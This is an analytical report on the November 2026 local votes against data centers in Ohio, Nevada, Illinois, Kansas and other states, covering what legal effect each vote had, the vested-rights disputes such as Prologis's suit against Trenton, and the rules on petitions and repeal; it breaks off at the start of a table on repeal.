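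Ohio law also exempts emergency ordinances from referendums. To pass one, a council needs a two-thirds majority and must state why the matter is urgent. If a council did this for a rezoning that four-fifths of voters had just refused, it would risk a lawsuit and its members would risk losing their seats. It would be more practical for the developer to look for land already zoned light industrial. The rezoning request suggests that the code allows data centers in that zone, at least with conditions, and the referendum did not change that. But a site for 500 MW or more is hard to find, and the developer presumably had a reason for choosing residential land.

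### Boulder City

Boulder City's Question 1 asked whether to allow data centers on about 14,000 acres of the Eldorado Valley. Nearly 71% of voters said no (Heath, 2026, *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*). The city owns the land and leases parts of it for solar power, battery storage and a natural gas plant. Supporters wanted new revenue for when the solar leases expire, while opponents worried about water and power.

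Ownership gives the city more control than zoning does. A city that regulates private land must follow its own code, and an owner who meets the requirements can usually insist on a permit, but a city that owns the land can decline to sign a lease. Even if voters had said yes, a data center company would still have needed to agree with the city on a site, a rent and a term. The "no" vote leaves data centers off the list of uses for the valley, so there is no basis for negotiating a lease unless the city changes the list. The council referred this question to voters itself and could presumably do so again at a later election.

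The city has much less control over federal land inside its limits. Sheehan (2026) reported in *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land* that Townsite Solar 2 first asked to use city-owned land for a data center, then withdrew the request and turned to a nearby federal site. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages the site, approved the project in June, but the city challenged the approval before a federal appeals board and won in October. The November vote did not affect that ruling and would not prevent a new federal approval.

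### A single tract or the whole city

The votes in Wilmington and Boulder City each concerned specific land, and neither settled whether a data center could open elsewhere in the city. Boulder City's vote came closer to a general rule because it dealt with a list of permitted uses and covered a tract larger than many cities.

If voters reject a rezoning for one parcel, the developer can choose when and where to try again, and opponents must watch for the next rezoning and collect signatures within a short deadline. A citywide change to the permitted uses shifts the burden to the developer, who must persuade the city or its voters to amend the law before any site becomes available.

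At least one measure approved in November, Alhambra's citywide ban, made such a change, and Edgewater reached a similar result through its charter. The two Adams County measures did not, because data centers can still open there on suitably zoned sites.

### Advisory questions in Illinois

All seven Illinois questions were advisory, largely because state law gives residents few ways to force a binding vote. According to Macoupin County's *Initiating a Referendum*, a referendum binds a local government only if a statute says so, as with some bond issues and tax increases. All other questions are advisory and only measure public opinion. Residents can put an advisory question on the ballot with signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast for governor in the area, and voters at a township meeting can add one without a petition.

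In Illinois, more than 100 residents of the City of Bloomington Township voted unanimously at a June meeting to ask voters about a permanent moratorium, according to a local report collected in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). The city council had already passed a six-month pause on large data centers in May. In November, 77.5% of voters supported a moratorium on hyperscale data centers.

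The result did not extend the council's pause, which was due to expire in November unless the council renewed it. *Voters signal rejection of data centers, grocery tax and pro-Israel laws* (Marello and Warnecke, 2026) describes the area's advisory questions as "not actionable". The city has published draft regulations for data center developers, which suggests it expects to allow some projects under conditions. If so, its policy is milder than the permanent moratorium the township meeting wanted, which would amount to a ban.

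Voters in four Madison County townships opposed data center development, with 83.27% against it in Chouteau and at least 74% against it in Granite City, Nameoki and Venice. All four townships overlap with the city of Granite City, where officials heard public comment in the spring on a proposal for two sites along an industrial corridor. Some speakers welcomed the union jobs, and others feared higher electricity bills. Township boards may run services such as water and sewers, but the city would normally decide on zoning within its limits. The votes were therefore weak, because they were nonbinding and the townships would not control the main decision.

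The seventh Illinois question was probably in Morgan County. WLDS's *Nov Ref on Data Centers?* (2026) reported in July that two local groups were petitioning to ask voters whether there should be "restrictions imposed on the construction of data centers" in the county. That wording fits Trapnell's report that one or more Illinois communities "backed restrictions", and the total of seven allows for one more question. A "yes" to that question would give county commissioners little guidance, because a noise limit and a complete ban are both restrictions. It also could not restrict the project that had alarmed the groups, an expansion on the county line that neighboring Sangamon County had approved.

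### Joliet

The largest project connected to an advisory vote was in Joliet, a city southwest of Chicago. Nearly 80% of voters there said the city council should not approve the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence, but the council had already approved one on 19 March, by 8 votes to 1.

That approval was for an annexation agreement, which sets the terms for bringing land into the city. The site covers 795 acres, and the developers, Hillwood and PowerHouse Data Centers, plan 24 two-story buildings that would use 1,800 MW when complete. They told the council they would start building in early 2027, open the first part by 2028 and keep building until 2032, according to The Herald-News' *Joliet OKs controversial 795-acre data center* (2026).

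The council had strong financial reasons to approve the project and has the same reasons not to reverse that decision. Joliet expects at least $310 million in property taxes over 30 years, and Hillwood has agreed to pay the city another $100 million as construction proceeds. Hillwood estimates the total for all local taxing bodies, including schools, at $2.1 billion. The public hearing lasted six and a half hours, so council members knew about the opposition before they voted.

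There is no sign that the council or the developers have changed their plans because of the November result. The project may still fail for another reason. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the local electric utility, had tried to cancel an agreement meant to secure the cost of connecting the site to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission, rejected the cancellation on 22 September. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects ComEd's cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract* that the developers had backed the agreement with a letter of credit for only $1.

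By 6 November, ComEd and the developers were in federal court over $587 million in advance payments. ComEd wants the money so that other customers do not have to cover the project's costs, and the developers are refusing to pay. The sum is about 3% of the project's estimated $20 billion cost. A developer that can raise the rest could presumably raise this too, but it may not want to put up so much before it has a tenant or a firm date for power.

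### New Jersey and the political effect

Voters in one New Jersey community rejected an advisory question that favored data centers. As in Illinois, local officials still make the decision. They may follow the vote anyway, because ignoring a clear answer after asking for residents' opinion would embarrass the council.

The size of these majorities may overstate the electoral risk to officials. Piqua's voters removed three commissioners over a data center, but Boulder City's mayor, Joe Hardy, won re-election with about 77% of the vote after saying he was open to one. Adam Schultheis, who campaigned for the city council mainly on opposing data centers, came third in a race for two seats. Hardy may have protected himself by voting to put the question on the ballot, which let residents reject data centers without rejecting him. An advisory question could similarly protect a council that has not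 yet made a decision.

Joliet's council had already decided, so its members cannot use the vote that way. Illinois cities hold their next regular local elections in April 2027, soon after the developers hope to break ground. Candidates could campaign on the advisory result, but by the time a new council takes office, the project might be under construction and the agreement would be expensive to break.

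### Results that changed no law

The nine advisory votes and the six refusals make up 15 of the 40 results against data centers, and none of the 15 changed any law.

| Place | Results | Immediate legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | 4 | The parcels stay rural residential |
| Boulder City, Nevada | 1 | Data centers stay off the list of uses for the Eldorado Valley |
| Ashville, Ohio | 1 | The resolution on talks with EdgeConneX falls |
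| Illinois | 7 | None |
| New Jersey | 1 | None |
| Ohio, one advisory question | 1 | None |

The 15 results also came from fewer than 15 separate disputes. Wilmington's four votes concerned one project, and the four Madison County votes took place in overlapping communities around one city. Together, these eight votes make up a fifth of the 40 results nationwide. The Wilmington votes still did more to stop a large AI data center than some of the new bans, because they blocked a $6 billion proposal on its chosen site, while Edgewater passed its ban before anyone had proposed a data center there.

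## Projects approved before the vote

Most November measures govern what developers may build in the future, but some passed when a developer already held permits or had filed an application. Whether those projects can go ahead depends on the developers' vested rights, which protect them from later rules. In Trenton, Ohio, the developer of a 250 MW data center has sued to keep building despite the city's new 25 MW cap.

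### When rights vest

Ohio protects developers from rule changes unusually early in the permit process. In *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (Matthias, 1960), an owner applied for a building permit and met every rule in force. The city refused the permit and, while the owner was suing, amended its zoning so that the building no longer complied. The state supreme court held that the right to the permit had vested when the owner filed the application, and that later rules could not take it away. The Ohio Attorney General describes this as the "minority view" among the states.

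Filing is enough only if the application meets all the requirements of that day. Buying land or talking to officials does not count.

This protection can apply even when voters approve the new restriction. In *Zaremba Development Co. v. City of Fairview Park* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 1992), a developer applied on 3 August 1990 to build multifamily housing on land zoned for it. Three days later the council adopted a single-family rezoning, which voters approved in November. The court ruled that the developer was still entitled to a permit. The council had been considering the change since May, before the developer bought the land, so a developer can apparently keep its rights even if it files to get ahead of a vote.

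After a local government issues a permit, the developer has to use it. In *Torok v. Jones* (Holmes, 1983), owners received zoning permits from a township but did very little before the permits expired. The court held that a permit holder must have substantially changed position, spent a substantial amount or taken on significant obligations in reliance on the permit. At one site, work worth less than 0.1% of the expected construction cost was not enough.

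An applicant can therefore have more protection than a permit holder. The court reasoned that a city that wrongly refuses a permit prevents the applicant from starting to build, while a permit holder has had the chance to start. A permit for something the rules forbid generally gives the developer no vested right to build it.

A 2013 Ohio Supreme Court ruling may extend protection further. The Boices owned a vacant lot in the village of Ottawa Hills, and lower courts had held that they had no vested right to build there because they had never done so, Court News Ohio reported. The Supreme Court sided with the Boices. According to the Toledo Blade's *High court backs Ottawa Hills resident* (2013), the village's solicitor thought the decision extended protection to uses that an owner had only expected to make of the land. The solicitor had lost the case and may have overstated its reach. Unlike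 the Boices, who risked being unable to build anything on their lot, an owner who cannot build a data center can usually build something else.

California is much stricter. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), its supreme court held that a developer gains a vested right only after doing substantial work and incurring substantial liabilities in good-faith reliance on a permit. Avco had spent more than $2 million preparing its land but had no building permits, so it had no vested right to put up the buildings. Developers can get earlier protection by negotiating a development agreement, a contract that fixes the rules for a project.

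| Position when the rule changes | Ohio | California |
|---|---|---|
| Land bought, no application | Usually unprotected | Unprotected |
| Complete application on file that meets current rules | Protected | Usually unprotected |
| Permit issued, almost no work or spending | Probably unprotected | Unprotected |
| Building permit issued, substantial work in reliance on it | Protected | Protected |

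### The Trenton project

Trenton's government helped create the project that its voters later tried to stop. The city agreed to sell the developer, Prologis, about 140 acres of former farmland in an industrial park, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). Prologis plans to build a data center of nearly one million square feet there for Amazon Web Services.

In 2025 Trenton amended its zoning to allow data centers in the industrial district. It began approving plans for the project that September and issued a zoning certificate on 16 December, which Prologis calls a "formal determination" that the use was authorized. A neighbor appealed the site plan approval on 29 April 2026. Prologis says the city kept issuing permits while the appeal was pending, and the appeal failed in June. (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*)

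In August, when the Ohio Supreme Court was deciding whether the cap should go to voters, the project company told the court that it had already spent $38 million, the Herald-Star (2026) reported. By November, Prologis put the figure at more than $42 million.

Voters approved the cap on 3 November. Shakur (2026) reported in *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* that the matter was back before city leaders two days later, and that it was still unclear whether the cap applied to Prologis. On 9 November, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. Prologis sued the city in federal court on 12 November. The city said it would defend the lawsuit, and in mid-November it was still reviewing the residents' demand. Knobel (2026) reported in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* that construction continued after Prologis sued.

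### Why the residents want to join the case

On 19 November the residents asked the court to let them intervene, which would make them parties to the case. Their lawyers argued that the city and Prologis, though formally opponents, "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). This argument supports their request because federal court rules generally let outsiders join a case if it could harm their interests and the existing parties do not represent those interests adequately.

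The city's record gives the residents good evidence. Trenton rezoned for the project, sold the land and opposed the residents' effort to get the cap on the ballot. It also has money at stake. WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) reports that the city expects about $513,000 a year in property taxes from the project during the abatement and $1.87 million a year afterward. The city can reply that it has promised to defend the amendment and that courts usually assume a government represents its residents.

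The residents have reason to worry about a settlement. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials refused to rezone land for an AI data center in September 2025, and the developer, Related Digital, sued. The next month, the two sides negotiated a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as an order. ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported that the judgment let the project proceed in return for commitments that included $14 million for the community. A resident who objected had to go to court to challenge the judgment.

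A similar agreement in Trenton could exempt Prologis before any judge decided whether the cap applied to its project. As parties, the residents could object to it and perhaps appeal, but they normally could not veto it. By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling on the residents' request or on the cap itself.

### The claims and the possible answers

Prologis argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and cannot apply to what it calls a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project". The residents' lawyers argue that the city should revoke the certificate, but this depends on the amendment overriding the certificate. The replies given here for the residents seem to be the strongest under existing law, though their lawyers may choose others.

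Prologis's best claim is that it has vested rights. The claim has three premises: the city validly approved the project, Prologis spent substantial sums relying on that approval, and Ohio law protects a developer in that position from later rule changes.

Residents could challenge the first premise by arguing that a zoning certificate is not a building permit. The court in *Torok* was willing to consider reliance on zoning permits, so the certificate probably gives Prologis some protection. But a large project needs many permits, and the residents would have a better argument against any that Prologis had not applied for when the cap took effect. They could also argue that the site plan approval was unlawful, although the June decision makes that harder.

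Prologis's reported spending of $42 million is about 1.7% of the project's likely cost. At about $10 million per megawatt, the rate for the campus once planned in Janesville, 250 MW would cost $2.5 billion. "Substantially constructed" therefore looks like an exaggeration, and workers were still preparing the ground in August. But the test in *Torok* also covers substantial spending and obligations, and Prologis has spent at least 17 times the share of project cost that the court found too small. Residents could argue that Prologis spent some of the money after it knew about the petition, but only about $4 million of the reported total came after the August court filing. The developer in *Zaremba* also kept its rights despite applying while a rezoning was pending.

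The residents' most interesting reply to the third premise is that Trenton's voters are not a council, and the rule in *Gibson*, as the Ohio Supreme Court (1971) quoted it, covers what "a municipal council may not" do. The voters also changed the charter, which ranks above ordinances. *Zaremba* weakens this reply because voters had approved that rezoning too, but it does not fully settle the question because the Fairview Park vote concerned an ordinance. A court would still need a good reason to let voters cancel a right that their council could not cancel.

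Prologis also argues that the amendment cannot retroactively invalidate earlier approvals. Residents can answer that the cap forbids only future construction. But under Ohio's 1971 decision, the date of the permit application is crucial, so stopping a project that applied under the old rules can be retroactive even if most of the building work lies ahead. This claim therefore depends largely on the same facts as the vested rights claim.

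Developers who call a local restriction unconstitutional often rely on due process. One version of the argument is that a permit is property, so a government must give notice and a hearing before taking it away. This argument is weak against the vote itself, because lawmakers, including voters, do not owe every affected owner a hearing before they pass a general rule. It is stronger against the revocation that residents have demanded, because canceling one company's certificate is a decision about that company. The city would be wise to hold a hearing first.

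Prologis could also argue that the cap is arbitrary because its project was the only data center under construction in Trenton and the campaign targeted it. But limiting electricity demand is clearly related to concerns about the grid, and other Ohio cities adopted the same limit. The US Supreme Court also rejected a similar claim from Ohio in *City of Cuyahoga Falls v. Buckeye Community Hope Foundation* (2003). It found nothing arbitrary in a city's refusal to issue building permits for a housing project while a referendum on the site plan was pending.

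A takings claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A regulation can count as a taking if it removes all economic value from land. A claim on that ground would probably fail in Trenton because the site could still hold a warehouse or a 24 MW data center. When a regulation leaves some value, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. Prologis's expectations are unusually well founded because the city sold it the land and approved the use. Residents can reply that the cap applies generally and leaves the owner with valuable industrial land.

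The usual remedy for a taking is compensation, so Prologis could win this claim without getting permission to build. Even a $42 million award would be a serious problem for Trenton, a city of 15,000. It equals about $2,800 per resident, or 82 times the annual property taxes the city expects during the abatement. The threat of such an award could push the city to settle even if its lawyers think the cap is valid.

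### An exemption or a ruling against the cap

Prologis can win without overturning the cap. If a judge finds that it has vested rights, the ruling would exempt its project, but the charter amendment would still limit everyone else's data centers in Trenton to 25 MW.

The exempt data center would become a nonconforming use, the legal term for a lawful use that predates a rule against it. If Prologis later wanted to add a second building or raise demand to 400 MW, the city could argue that the cap applied to the addition.

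Getting the cap itself struck down would be much harder than winning an exemption, because Prologis would have to show that the cap is invalid in general, including on empty land where nobody has applied for anything. Vested rights would not help, because the owner of that land has none. A ruling that the limit was arbitrary would help, and developers could use its reasoning against the same limit in Sunbury, Defiance and other Ohio cities, though it would not automatically bind other courts. An exemption would be useful mainly to companies with comparable approvals.

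A judge might avoid the constitutional questions by reading the amendment to cover only projects without prior approval. The judge could also ask the Ohio Supreme Court to decide the state-law question, which might take months. Work that Prologis does while the cap is in effect may add little to its legal claim, because the company knows about the cap. But courts are reluctant to order a company to abandon a nearly finished building.

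An exemption for Prologis is more likely than a ruling against the cap. *Gibson* and *Zaremba* strongly support the company, which has an official certificate and has spent heavily. An exemption would leave the cap in place, but the residents who campaigned for it would lose the dispute that mattered most to them.

### Sunbury and other disputes over timing

Amazon's planned data center in Sunbury appears less protected. City manager Daryl Hennessy said the cap would take effect when the county elections board certified the results, and that lawyers were still working out what it meant for the "announced" project. Trey Dockendorf, a resident who supported the measure, argues the vote should stop the project because the city has not approved a development agreement, according to Focal News' *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026).

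The lack of an agreement suggests that the project is at an early stage, but under *Gibson* that may not settle whether the cap applies. It matters more whether Amazon filed a complete permit application before the cap took effect. Even an application filed between election day and certification might be protected. If Amazon had only announced its plans and negotiated with the city, the cap very probably applies.

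Another Ohio case shows how disputes can arise over filing dates. Bristolville 25 Developer says it submitted plans for a $3.6 billion data center in Lordstown on 20 October 2025, two weeks before the village council voted 6–0 for a ban. The developer asked the Ohio Supreme Court to order the village to review the plans, The Business Journal reported. The village denied blocking the project and said it had repealed the ban, according to WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer’s legal action in Ohio Supreme Court*. It also admitted that its zoning office was closed on 20 and 21 October because of illness. Even a 22 October filing would predate the ban by 12 days, so whether the plans were complete may matter more than the closure.

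K-Nova, another developer, relies on the same rule against an Ohio village that adopted a moratorium weeks after K-Nova applied. K-Nova says its land is restricted to data center use, the Scioto Post reported. If so, K-Nova has a better argument than Prologis that the moratorium leaves its land without a practical use.

Urbana's city council unanimously reversed zoning changes that had allowed data centers on land where Thor Equities planned a campus of about 230 acres, and it enacted a 12-month moratorium. Thor sued in federal court days later, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project*. Voters have since approved the city's charter amendment. To build, Thor would therefore need both a ruling against the council's actions and a right that survives the amendment, most likely through an application it filed while the zoning still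 allowed the project.

Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided a similar dispute by applying its old zoning rules. On 12 November, the day Prologis sued Trenton, Bethlehem's planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data center on an industrial site of nearly seven acres. The developers had submitted their plans before the city adopted new data center zoning in October. Giella reported that chairman Rob Melosky said the commission therefore had to judge the application against "the old zoning ordinance".

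Even with the approval, the Bethlehem developers still need the state to approve their sewer and stormwater plans before they can get building permits. They also said they were trying to meet as many of the new zoning standards as possible, which may reduce local opposition but is not a condition of their vested rights.

### Lawsuits beyond Ohio

Developers have also sued over restrictions that local officials adopted without a popular vote. In several federal cases, they claim that moratoria target their projects and deny them due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. Early results do not show that courts will generally accept these claims.

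The quickest success came in Hill County, Texas, where a company sued over a one-year moratorium that it said had made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless. It challenged the county's authority and sought compensation, the law firm K&L Gates (2026) reported. The *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), filed on 27 May, also alleges violations of due process. The county rescinded the moratorium about a week later and the case ended without a ruling on the constitutional claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The challenge to the county's authority may have been a more serious threat than those claims, because Texas counties lack home rule.

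A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed another challenge to a moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about the kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may file again. Due process and takings claims both require the developer to identify the property at stake, such as land, a purchase option or a permit. Prologis should have less trouble identifying its property interest because it owns the site and holds a zoning certificate.

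In Kentucky, the developer Kentucky Industrial Alliance (2026) makes a narrower claim against Cave City, arguing that it has a vested right to have the planning commission hear the development plan it had already filed. If the company wins, the commission would have to hear the plan but could still reject it for failing to meet the applicable rules.

The largest set of constitutional claims comes from Monroe Township, New Jersey. The Jersey Vindicator reported that Hexa, a developer, won planning board approval in January 2026 for two warehouses and intended to convert the larger one into a data center. The township banned data centers in April and later denied Hexa's application to build one. Hexa sued on 5 June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the township moved the case to federal court. The outcome may depend largely on whether the January approval covered a data center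 or only a warehouse.

Each of Hexa's claims seeks more than $300 million, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. One claim is that a total ban violates the First Amendment because data centers support electronic communication. This argument looks weak, since the ban regulates buildings regardless of what anyone says through them. If a court accepted it, though, full bans such as those in Alhambra and Edgewater would be at greater risk than Ohio's power caps, which allow smaller facilities.

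A developer argues that Andover, also in New Jersey, used an invalid process to adopt its ban, the Township Journal reported. That may be easier to prove than a constitutional violation, but a township that loses can often adopt the ban again through a valid process. By August, more than 25 New Jersey municipalities had banned data centers and only Monroe and Andover had faced lawsuits, according to *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026). Most bans probably draw no lawsuit because no developer has spent enough in the town to make one worthwhile.

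In October, a Wisconsin judge upheld Port Washington's voter-approved ordinance requiring public votes on certain tax districts, rejecting a challenge from a regional business group (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*). The ordinance applies to future development, so the case did not raise the vested rights problem in Trenton. Trenton's petitioners could have avoided that problem by exempting projects that already had permits, but that would have exempted the only data center under construction in the city.

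## Whether the vote was valid and who can repeal the result

Vested rights can exempt one developer from a voter-approved restriction. The restriction can also end for everyone if a court finds that the question should not have gone to voters, or if a later council or electorate repeals it. State law governs both possibilities, and identically worded bans can last for very different lengths of time depending on the state and the legal instrument.

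### Legislative and administrative acts

In most states, residents can use an initiative or a referendum only on legislative acts, which make new rules, such as a zoning code. An administrative act applies an existing rule, as when an official checks a building plan against the code and issues a permit. Quinn Hughes, a lawyer for petitioners in Emporia, Kansas, explained the limit to O'Shea Becker in *Can Kansas voters block data centers* by saying that some decisions are not the electorate's business. If permits went to a popular vote, an owner who had met the code could be denied a permit because the neighbors objected.

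A court can use this distinction to undo a vote years later. In 1996, voters in Cuyahoga Falls, Ohio, rejected an ordinance approving the site plan for a housing project. The Ohio Supreme Court threw out the result in *Buckeye Community Hope Foundation v. Cuyahoga Falls* (1998). It held that approving a site plan under existing zoning is administrative, even when a council does it by ordinance, and that a city charter cannot give voters a wider power of referendum than the state constitution does. In 2003, the US Supreme Court rejected a federal claim from the same dispute, but its ruling did not revive the vote.

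That ruling is a problem for Grove City's charter amendment, which requires voters to decide on individual projects. A developer whose project already complied with the zoning could argue that the vote is administrative and that the charter cannot require it. The city could reply that residents are making a policy choice, not applying the code, because the vote comes before its normal review. That argument is stronger for a site that still needs annexation or rezoning, as the Headwaters land did, than for one already zoned for the project. Ohio's power caps mostly avoid the problem because each sets a general rule for a whole city.

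Councils sometimes try to block a referendum on an act by calling it an emergency. Ashville did this for its resolution on talks with EdgeConneX, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*. The state supreme court found that the village had not explained why waiting 30 days would delay the project, so the resolution was not exempt from a referendum. The court treated whether the resolution was legislative or administrative as a separate question. The referendum went ahead, and voters rejected the resolution.

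### Emporia

Emporia voters approved a data center ban that had no legal effect on election day and may never have any. The dispute began on 2 June 2026, when a hyperscale project became public. The next day, the city voted to annex 1,000 acres for it, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As data center debate heats up this Kansas town* (2026). Residents filed an initiative petition on 14 July, and the county election officer certified the signatures a week later.

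The proposed ordinance prohibits "High Impact Data Centers", which it defines as those with a peak load above 10 MW or a daily water draw above 100,000 gallons. The facilities it lists include AI training sites. The two limits probably cover similar buildings. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a commonly cited average for data centers, a site would reach the water limit at just under 9 MW. A site that uses little water could hold about 5,000 AI accelerators at 2 kW each within the power limit, compared with 12,500 under Ohio's cap.

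Kansas law (K.S.A. 12-3013) requires a city that receives a valid petition to either pass the ordinance unchanged or call an election. Emporia instead asked the Lyon County District Court whether the ordinance was a proper subject for an initiative. On 20 August the court ordered the city to put it on the November ballot. The same order suspended the ordinance's publication, enforcement and any other legal effect "regardless of the election outcome", Bot Mutiny reported from city documents. The city complied on 26 August but maintained that the ordinance was administrative.

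Voters then approved the ordinance, but it cannot take effect while the litigation continues, according to Techstrong.it, and no final judgment had been reported by early December. Kansas had three measures in November, in Emporia, El Dorado and Ottawa, and Ballotpedia counts three approved partial bans in the state. Kansas Press Association's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026) also names Harwood as the only place where a restriction failed.

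The case depends on whether the ordinance is mainly legislative or mainly administrative. Under guidelines the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *City of Wichita v. Kansas Taxpayers Network* (1994), a new, permanent and general rule is usually legislative. A measure is more likely to be administrative if it deals with a small part of a larger policy, requires specialized knowledge of city government, or concerns a power that the state gave specifically to the city's governing body.

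Emporia's ordinance looks legislative under the first of these guidelines because it names no project and would apply throughout the city for years. Michelle Stewart, a lawyer advising the city commission in nearby Ottawa, made the clearest opposing argument. She said that a similar petition there concerned only "a segment of the city's existing development plans" and would stop the city from carrying out its zoning code. This argument goes too far because almost any new restriction stops a city from allowing something that its existing rules permit. By Stewart's reasoning, very few land-use initiatives could qualify.

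Emporia may have a better argument under the state's zoning statutes, which normally require a planning commission to hold a hearing before a city changes its zoning, a step that an initiative skips. The proposed ordinance also takes its penalties from the city's zoning regulations, which makes it easier to argue that the ordinance is a zoning amendment adopted through the wrong procedure.

Other Kansas courts have mostly sided with petitioners. In El Dorado, where residents submitted about 700 signatures for a ban on high-impact data centers and certain battery storage systems, a judge ruled in August that the proposal was legislative. City commissioners then put it on the ballot. In Ottawa, commissioners followed Stewart's advice and took no action, so residents went to court. A judge ordered the vote but postponed deciding whether the measure was legislative, KSHB 41 reported. *Ottawa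 residents win case against city* (O'Shea Becker, 2026) reports that the court ruled for the residents' group, Ottawa United, on 20 October. Two weeks later, voters approved the measure by a wide margin.

A fourth city, Edgerton, received a petition with the same limits as Emporia's. Ledonne (2026) reported in *Edgerton to decide on approving citizen petition* that, after a November court ruling on the petition's nature, the city had to decide whether to approve it. A city faces this choice when a petition is valid, so the judge probably found this one legislative too.

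None of these rulings binds the judge in Emporia, and an appeals court could disagree with all of them. The Wichita petitioners, who wanted a vote on the city's stormwater charges, lost their case. Emporia's residents still seem more likely to win than the city. If they do, the stay should end and the ordinance can take effect. If they lose, their vote will have no legal force, like an advisory question in Illinois.

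Delay could help the developer, Kanza Park Place LLC, even if the residents win. Kansas protects a nonresidential project from new rules once it has all its permits and has completed substantial work, and a long stay would give the company time to reach that point. The annexation helps the residents, though, because it brought the land under city ordinances.

### Questions that judges kept off the ballot

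Judges in Maryland and Missouri blocked planned votes, and neither ruling seems to have depended on whether the measure would make a rule or apply an existing one.

Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, gathered enough signatures for a referendum on an ordinance that rezoned 838 acres and created a 2,615-acre data center overlay zone, where special rules apply on top of the ordinary zoning. In June 2026 a judge agreed with developers that, under the county's charter, an ordinance is not a "law" that voters can challenge by referendum (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, were able to defeat a data center rezoning by referendum because Ohio law let them vote on it.

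In the Missouri case, Independence had granted an AI data center more than $6 billion in tax breaks, including a 90% reduction for 20 years. Residents filed a petition the day after the council acted. The city argued that the ordinance had taken effect, so it was too late for a referendum. Residents argued that the ordinance could not take effect until the referendum process was over. KCUR (2026) reported that the judge ruled for the city on 25 March.

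The residents' argument is partly persuasive. If a council can prevent a referendum by making an ordinance effective at once, residents can hold one only when the council allows it. But cities need to sign contracts and sell bonds on a predictable schedule, and a charter can reasonably exempt those decisions from referendums. Residents who want a say over incentives are better off adopting a general rule before a deal exists, as residents of Port Washington did.

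Opponents in Port Washington also tried to stop the vote there in advance. In February a judge refused, saying that courts should not halt an election or rule on an ordinance that was not yet in place, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The business groups had to wait until voters approved the ordinance to challenge it, and in October they lost on the merits.

A city can also keep a question off the ballot for a time because lawsuits are slow. Edgerton's council voted 3–1 in July to ask a court whether residents' anti-data center petition was valid, and the city named residents as defendants. A judge dismissed that suit in September. Gaug (2026) reported in *Judge dismisses Edgerton’s lawsuit against residents who filed anti-data center petition* that another lawsuit, filed by a resident against the city clerk, was due for a hearing in late September, after the 19 September deadline for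 the November ballot. The residents' question missed that ballot, even though the later ruling appears to have favored them.

Emporia's court ordered the vote before ruling on whether it was valid. Voting first costs little when an election is already taking place, and it keeps the timing of a court ruling from determining the outcome. But residents have to campaign and vote without knowing whether the result will count.

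### Trenton's 128 signatures

Trenton's dispute was about how many signatures a charter petition needed. Residents filed their petition on 8 July, and the county elections board found 336 valid signatures. The city council rejected the petition on 3 August because it thought the law required 820.

Both numbers came from the same 10% rule. Article XVIII, section 9 of the Ohio Constitution requires signatures from "ten per centum of the electors of the municipality". The council read "electors" as all 8,197 registered voters in Trenton. Residents pointed to section 14 of the same article, which bases petition percentages on the total vote at the last general municipal election. In November 2025, 1,277 people voted, so the residents calculated that they needed 128 signatures.

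The Ohio Supreme Court agreed with them on 1 September in *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026-Ohio-3406). It had read the two sections together in a 1996 case and kept to that reading. Trenton argued that its own charter had adopted section 9, so section 14 did not apply. Court News Ohio noted that the court had addressed a similar argument in a 2015 case from the city of Kent. The court concluded that once a petition has enough signatures, the council has a "mandatory constitutional duty" to send it on. The company building the Trenton data center had joined the case on the council's side.

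The residents asked the court to order the amendment onto the 3 November ballot. The court treated the 3 November vote as a state election and instead told the city to hold a special election 60 to 120 days after the council passed the necessary ordinance. The special election could still take place on 3 November if the council passed the ordinance by 4 September, three days after the ruling.

The 128 signatures are 1.6% of Trenton's registered voters. The council's figure of 820 would have equaled 64% of the people who voted in 2025. Low turnout in municipal elections therefore makes it easy to propose a charter amendment, the most durable kind of local law in Ohio.

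A repeal is just as easy to propose. A developer, a construction union or a group of landowners would need the same 128 signatures, and the constitution sets no waiting period. They could also time the petition so that no regular municipal election falls within the 60-to-120-day window. The city would then have to hold a special election, and few people may turn out. If half of Trenton's registered voters took part in November 2026, then with 80% in favor, about 3,280 people approved the cap, but 639 votes could repeal it in an election with 2025's turnout.

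Repeal would still be hard to win in the near future. The cap's supporters have shown that they can organize, and a well-funded repeal campaign by a data center company would probably mobilize them again. The risk of repeal grows later, after the original campaigners have moved away or lost interest. A developer can afford to try several times, and one win is enough if it then files a complete application before residents can restore the cap.

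### Who can repeal a voter-approved limit

Voters in all the states below can repeal measures that earlier voters adopted. The states differ mainly in when, if ever, a council can repeal one without voter approval.

| Instrument | Example | When the council can repeal it alone | How repeal can reach the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
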